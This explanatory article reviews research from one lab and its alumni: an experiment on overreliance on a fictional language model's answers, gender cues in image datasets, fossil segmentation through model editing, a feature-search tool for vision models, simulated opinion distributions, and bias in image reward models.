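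The team then ran an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional language model. Theta's answers were wrong half the time. The answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. An explanation here means details that support the answer. Unlike a heatmap, it isn't meant to show how the model reached its answer, though many people in the think-aloud study assumed it was.

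| What Theta provided | Participants correct when Theta was right | Participants correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. When it was wrong, participants rated its justification at 5.51 out of 7 with an explanation and 2.81 without. Those who saw an explanation were also more confident in their own answers but correct less often. The Merlin interviews couldn't have revealed a gap like this, because they recorded only what people thought of the explanations.

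Sources alone were best for catching mistakes, but the best choice overall depends on how often the model is right. With Theta right half the time, people averaged 52.6% accuracy with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and an explanation. If the percentages in the table stayed the same for a better model, the combination would give higher accuracy once the model was right more than about 57% of the time. Current models are usually well above that on factual questions. Adding explanations could therefore raise people's overall accuracy while leaving more of the model's remaining mistakes unnoticed. Kim and colleagues didn't test other levels of model accuracy, so this is a rough estimate.

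The sources were real and mostly accurate, unlike some that chatbots provide. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so the sources may not account for the whole difference.

People opened sources 63.8% of the time in the think-aloud study, compared with 25.8% in the experiment. Having to describe what they were doing may have made them more careful. Merlin users were also talking to researchers, and may have described more checking than they usually do.

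Contradictions also seemed to make people more wary. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave figures that put the share at about half. Participants were correct 30.3% of the time with these explanations and 16.7% with the consistent ones. But there were only three such questions, and something else about them could have made the mistakes easier to spot.

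### From single answers to conversations

Kim is also the third of 17 authors on *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), which argues that experiments like this one miss much of how people use chatbots. The paper explains that researchers usually count how often people agree with an AI or drop their own answer for the AI's. These counts work when there is one decision to make and one correct answer. But a chatbot can influence someone gradually over a long conversation, its answers can be partly right, and a question about a relationship may have no correct answer.

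The paper suggests tracking how much of a model's text people keep, whether they check it, and how things turn out for them, if necessary weeks later. But outcomes are an awkward measure, because good advice can turn out badly. Under one proposed definition, a person overrelies on a model if they follow its advice and don't get the result they wanted, so bad luck would sometimes count as poor judgement.

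Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence so far of how common overreliance on language models is in everyday use, partly because suitable measures are lacking. They don't expect better models to solve overreliance, because more convincing answers will make the remaining errors harder to notice.

Kim now works at Microsoft Research in New York on measuring and reducing overreliance. Microsoft lists her as a senior researcher in its group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, which she collaborated with during her PhD. She joined from Apple.

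Panigrahi, who began her PhD at Illinois in 2025, has also helped run a workshop on explainable AI at CVPR, a major computer vision conference. According to Kim's list of organisers, Fong ran it with Kim, Ramaswamy and three others in 2023. Panigrahi was an organiser with Kim and Ramaswamy in 2024 and 2025, when Fong was no longer listed.

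## Undergraduate projects on image datasets, fossils and model features

For her senior thesis, Nicole Meister led a project with master's student Dora Zhao on the photos used to train vision models. Some models work less well for women than for men, and many researchers had tried to fix this by hiding gender from the model, for example by covering the people in its training photos. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) examines how much information about gender remains when the people are hidden.

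Fong was the fifth of six authors and brought her knowledge of explainable AI. The team covered parts of photos, as in the masking method from her doctorate, but trained a new model after each change to see what the photos still contained.

### Removing information step by step

A gender artifact is a visual cue in a dataset that correlates with perceived gender labels and that a classifier can learn. The team looked for cues that people could also name, such as colour or pose. They mainly used COCO, a popular dataset of everyday scenes, and took the labels from the photos' captions. The labels "female" and "male" therefore record how the person in the photo looked to the caption writer, which may differ from that person's gender identity.

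The team removed information from the photos in stages. At each stage, they trained a classifier on the altered photos and tested it on others altered in the same way. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the area under the ROC curve. Given one photo with each label, a classifier with an AUC of 70% ranks the pair correctly 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

| What the classifier could use | AUC on COCO |
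|---|---|
| Full photo | 93.4% |
| Person on a black background | 92.7% |
| Background, with the person's silhouette blanked out | 79.6% |
| List of the objects in the photo | 75.4% |
| Person's silhouette alone | 74.8% |
| Background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| Positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| Rectangle alone | 58.0% |
| Average colour of the photo | 58.0% |

The average colour is only three numbers, for red, green and blue. Meister and colleagues think it helps predict the gender label because many photos of people labelled male show grassy sports fields, while many of those labelled female are close-ups, generally of people with lighter skin. People labelled female also filled more of the photo, 18% on average compared with 13% for people labelled male.

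Fong told Aldoubosh that the team kept expecting the next version to be too hard for the classifier. The AUC fell to 51.9%, almost chance, only when the photos were both shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels and turned black and white.

The cues also appeared in a second dataset, OpenImages, where average colour gave an AUC of 59.1%. A classifier trained on COCO images with rectangles over the people still scored 60.7% on OpenImages.

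### Blindness or awareness

Fairness through blindness means removing information about gender so that a model can't use it, while fairness through awareness means keeping the information and using it to check and correct the model. Under the second approach, developers might measure accuracy for each group or train a separate classifier for each.

The team argues that models should be aware of gender rather than blind to it. If cues to gender appear throughout a photo, covering the person leaves many of them in place, and removing the rest would also remove objects and scenery that the model needs for its task. Fong told Schwarz that models should be "robust and aware of protected classes", and in the podcast interview she compared blindness to the idea that ignoring gender would make hiring fair.

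The team ran an existing blindness method, which learns to erase the pixels that reveal gender, to see what it removes. Of the erased pixels, 76.8% were in the background, and on average the method erased about a fifth of the background, a real loss for a model that has to recognise objects. But most of a typical photo is background, so the method may still have erased people at a higher rate than their surroundings.

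The 58.0% for average colour is the most surprising result, but it is weak evidence against blindness. It is close to chance, and a method that cut the AUC from 93.4% to 58.0% would have removed most of what the classifier could use. The 70.8% matters more because blindness methods really do cover people with rectangles. That figure doesn't reflect the background alone, though, since the rectangle's size and shape are also cues.

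Meister and colleagues also don't claim that an artifact by itself makes a model perform unequally. Their classifiers were trained only to predict gender labels, so they learned any cue that helped. A model trained to recognise bicycles might ignore the same cues. The experiments show convincingly that covering people doesn't hide gender. They don't show that awareness produces fairer models, because they didn't compare a blind model with an aware one on a practical task.

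Awareness is also difficult because it usually needs gender labels. The team is wary of these, and suggests that a classifier's "female" label might mean something like "the person most likely to be holding an umbrella".

Fong had earlier co-authored a 2020 workshop paper on a method closer to ignoring gender. The method trains a network to keep gender internally separate from objects such as ovens.

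### Finding fossils in slices of rock

The fossil project that Indu Panigrahi brought to Fong began as a junior paper. The other team members were the geoscientist Adam Maloof and Ryan Manzuk, who had studied the same rock sample together.

The fossils are archaeocyathids, extinct sponges that built reefs. They are too delicate to remove from the rock, so geoscientists grind it down a layer at a time and photograph each new surface. If they outline the fossils in every photo, they can stack the outlines into a 3D model of the reef. A full stack has more than 3,000 images, and outlining the fossils in one photo takes about two hours, so a single rock would take about three years of full-time work.

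In *Improving Data-Efficient Fossil Segmentation via Model Editing*, Panigrahi, Manzuk and colleagues (2022) tried to automate fossil outlining with only ten labelled photos. They used six to train an existing model, Mask R-CNN, and kept four for validation and testing. The model often marked other things as archaeocyathids.

To find out why, the team painted over parts of the photos. First it painted every archaeocyathid the colour of the surrounding red mud. The model should then have found nothing, but it marked large areas of calcimicrobe, another kind of fossil, as archaeocyathids. Next the team painted everything except the archaeocyathids the colour of mud. The model's outlines improved considerably, so it could recognise archaeocyathids well enough when nothing similar was nearby.

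The model was also much less reliable at finding archaeocyathids filled with red mud than those with a porous texture. On average, it covered 67% of the area of a porous fossil but only 25% of a mud-filled one.

### Editing the model

Model editing changes a trained model's weights to correct a particular kind of mistake without retraining it from scratch. The team adapted a method that Shibani Santurkar and colleagues developed for image classifiers. In their example, they edited a model that misidentified vehicles on snow so that it treated snow like asphalt.

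For the fossils, the edit worked as follows:

1. Run an original training photo through the model and record what goes into a chosen layer.
2. Run the version with everything but the archaeocyathids painted as mud, and record what comes out of the same layer.
3. Adjust the layer's weights until the input from the original photo produces the output from the painted one.

The model should then treat anything that isn't an archaeocyathid as mud. The team edited five layers, which handle objects of different sizes. The team needed no new labels because the outlines in the training photos already showed which parts to paint.

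The team tested the edited models on 215 archaeocyathids in the four photos it had held back. Precision is the share of the marked area that belongs to the fossil, and recall is the share of the fossil that the model marked. Overlap, or intersection over union, falls when the model marks too much or too little.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
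| Best edit for precision | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Editing reduced the wrongly marked area from 14% to 9%, but increased the missed part of the fossil from 25% to 37%. Panigrahi and colleagues accept this because they would rather miss a few archaeocyathids than include material from other fossils, which would distort measurements of the 3D model. However, they calculated the missed part only for fossils that the model had found, so the increase means that it outlined less of each one, which could distort measurements too. Marking only the pixels the model is most confident about would make a similar trade, so editing is worth the effort only if it works better than that.

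Editing with one photo was enough. When the team used several in turn, the result mostly resembled an edit with the last photo alone. Replacing more of the photo helped. Replacing a single patch of calcimicrobe changed almost nothing, while replacing everything except the archaeocyathids gave the highest precision.

The second weakness was harder to fix. When the team pasted the porous texture over the archaeocyathids in the training photos, the model outlined them better. But editing the model to treat all archaeocyathids as porous improved none of the three scores on new photos, whichever training photo the team used. Making both changes in one edit gave even worse results, with precision between 0.76 and 0.82. Painting the photos therefore worked better for finding the model's weaknesses than editing the model did for repairing them. All the photos came from one rock, and the team warns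 that the results may not apply to other small datasets.

Panigrahi continued working on the problem in her senior thesis, on a model that learns from both labelled and unlabelled images. The thesis won the Outstanding Computer Science Senior Thesis Prize in 2023, according to Princeton University.

### Interactive Visual Feature Search

Devon Ulrich and Fong built a tool for exploring which parts of different images a model represents similarly. Fong had published a similar tool in 2021 with colleagues outside Princeton, but it compared only a handful of images at a time. Ulrich and Fong's tool searches a whole dataset, and they designed it to work with almost any vision model.

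The search relies on activations, the numbers a model calculates at each layer as it processes an image. At many layers these form a grid, in which each cell describes one part of the image with a long list of numbers. The search has five steps:

1. The user chooses a model, one of its layers and a set of images to search.
2. The user highlights a region of a photo, such as a wheel. The tool finds the grid cells under that region.
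3. It joins the numbers from those cells into one long list, *q*.
4. It moves the same shape across the grid of every other image and makes a list, *d*, at each position.
5. It compares each *d* with *q* and shows the regions with the highest scores.

The score is the cosine similarity, (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖). The tool multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results and divides by the product of the lists' vector lengths. The score is 1 when the numbers in the two lists are in the same proportions. The tool calculates and stores the dataset's grids in advance, so users get results immediately.

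An ordinary reverse image search is meant to find images that people would consider similar. Ulrich and Fong's search can return matches that look wrong, and those are often the useful ones. For example, one wildlife model had misclassified a cow as a horse. When Ulrich and Fong searched for the cow, the best matches from other cameras were horses, so the error was already present in the model's activations. With other animals, the same model matched photos from different cameras with scores of around 0.9, while patches of background scored above 0.7 only with photos from the same camera.

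They also studied a chest X-ray model that had correctly identified a patient's enlarged heart. Highlighting the heart brought up hearts from other patients with the condition, and X-rays showing the condition tended to have higher scores. Highlighting a lung brought up patients with mixed diagnoses, and the scores were almost the same with and without the condition. This suggests that the model's diagnosis was linked to the heart, but doesn't prove it, because a model can calculate something without using it in its answer.

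The tool can also check the result of model editing. The best matches for a snowy road included snow and ice before Santurkar and colleagues' edit, and asphalt and several cars afterwards. In another test, a model trained on photos without people could still match faces to other faces, though it sometimes highlighted the wrong part of the photo.

These demonstrations use selected images and don't show whether the tool would help people catch a model's mistakes, which HIVE examined for other explanations. Ulrich and Fong say that users should combine the tool with numerical tests.

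Princeton University lists six senior theses for Fong's lab up to 2023. Only Vedant Dhopte's, on interpreting networks by disabling some of their channels, is plainly about interpretability. The others, including Ulrich's on medical imaging, deal with fairness or practical applications.

### Meister's work on simulated opinions

At Stanford, Meister moved from studying images to studying language models, and Fong was not involved in this work. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) tested whether models can reproduce the spread of opinion within a group, such as Democrats or women. Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents, which works only if the simulated answers vary as real ones do.

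The team used survey questions about politics and values, and collected new data on which books people would like to read. It scored each model by the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the real group's answers, so a lower score is better. A baseline that gave every option an equal share scored 0.363.

The result depended heavily on how the team asked. GPT-4 scored 0.229 when it stated the percentages directly and 0.278 when it wrote out 30 individual answers. When the team read off the probabilities GPT-4 gave to each option, the score was 0.550, worse than if every option had been given an equal share. Meister and colleagues conclude that models can describe a group's opinions better than they can simulate them. Part of the difference is due to chance, because even 30 answers drawn from the real distribution would score 0.115 on average. All the models date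 from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

### Ramaswamy's work on image generators

Vikram Ramaswamy has continued to work on bias in vision models. He and Russakovsky co-wrote *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) with five others, who do not include Fong or Meister. The paper is about reward models, which score generated images for qualities such as appeal or how well they match a prompt. Developers use the scores to train image generators and choose between their outputs, so a bias in the scores can affect many images.

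The team first had image generators adjust a picture repeatedly to raise its score from a reward model. When they used a reward model called PickScore, the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. In another test, the prompts named an occupation but not a race. Optimizing for a reward model called HPS turned 89.2% of the images of non-White people into images that the team's classifier labelled White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward.

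The reward models seem to be at least partly responsible for the second result. Another possible explanation is that any further adjustment might have sent the generator back to its usual output, because the team had searched for starting points that would make it produce, say, an Asian doctor from the prompt "a photo of a doctor". But when the team lowered the score instead of raising it, the non-White subjects mostly stayed non-White.

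The team then compared scores for sets of images that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. Reward models tended to score a face higher for jobs held mostly by people of the same gender. This pattern was weaker when the images included uniforms and workplaces.

The team used CLIP, which has its own biases, to classify race and gender by comparing each image with photos of people who had reported their race and gender. The matched images also sometimes differed in details such as earrings or background. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested only one way of adjusting images, on generators that produce a picture in a single step.

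Human raters may be one source of such biases, since several reward models learn from people's choices between images. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that reward models trained on these choices also favour attractive faces. ImageReward was less affected than others, possibly because its raters' instructions put less weight on personal taste. Yet it was one of the two reward models that most often turned non-White subjects White, so such instructions may reduce the bias towards attractive faces without removing racial bias.
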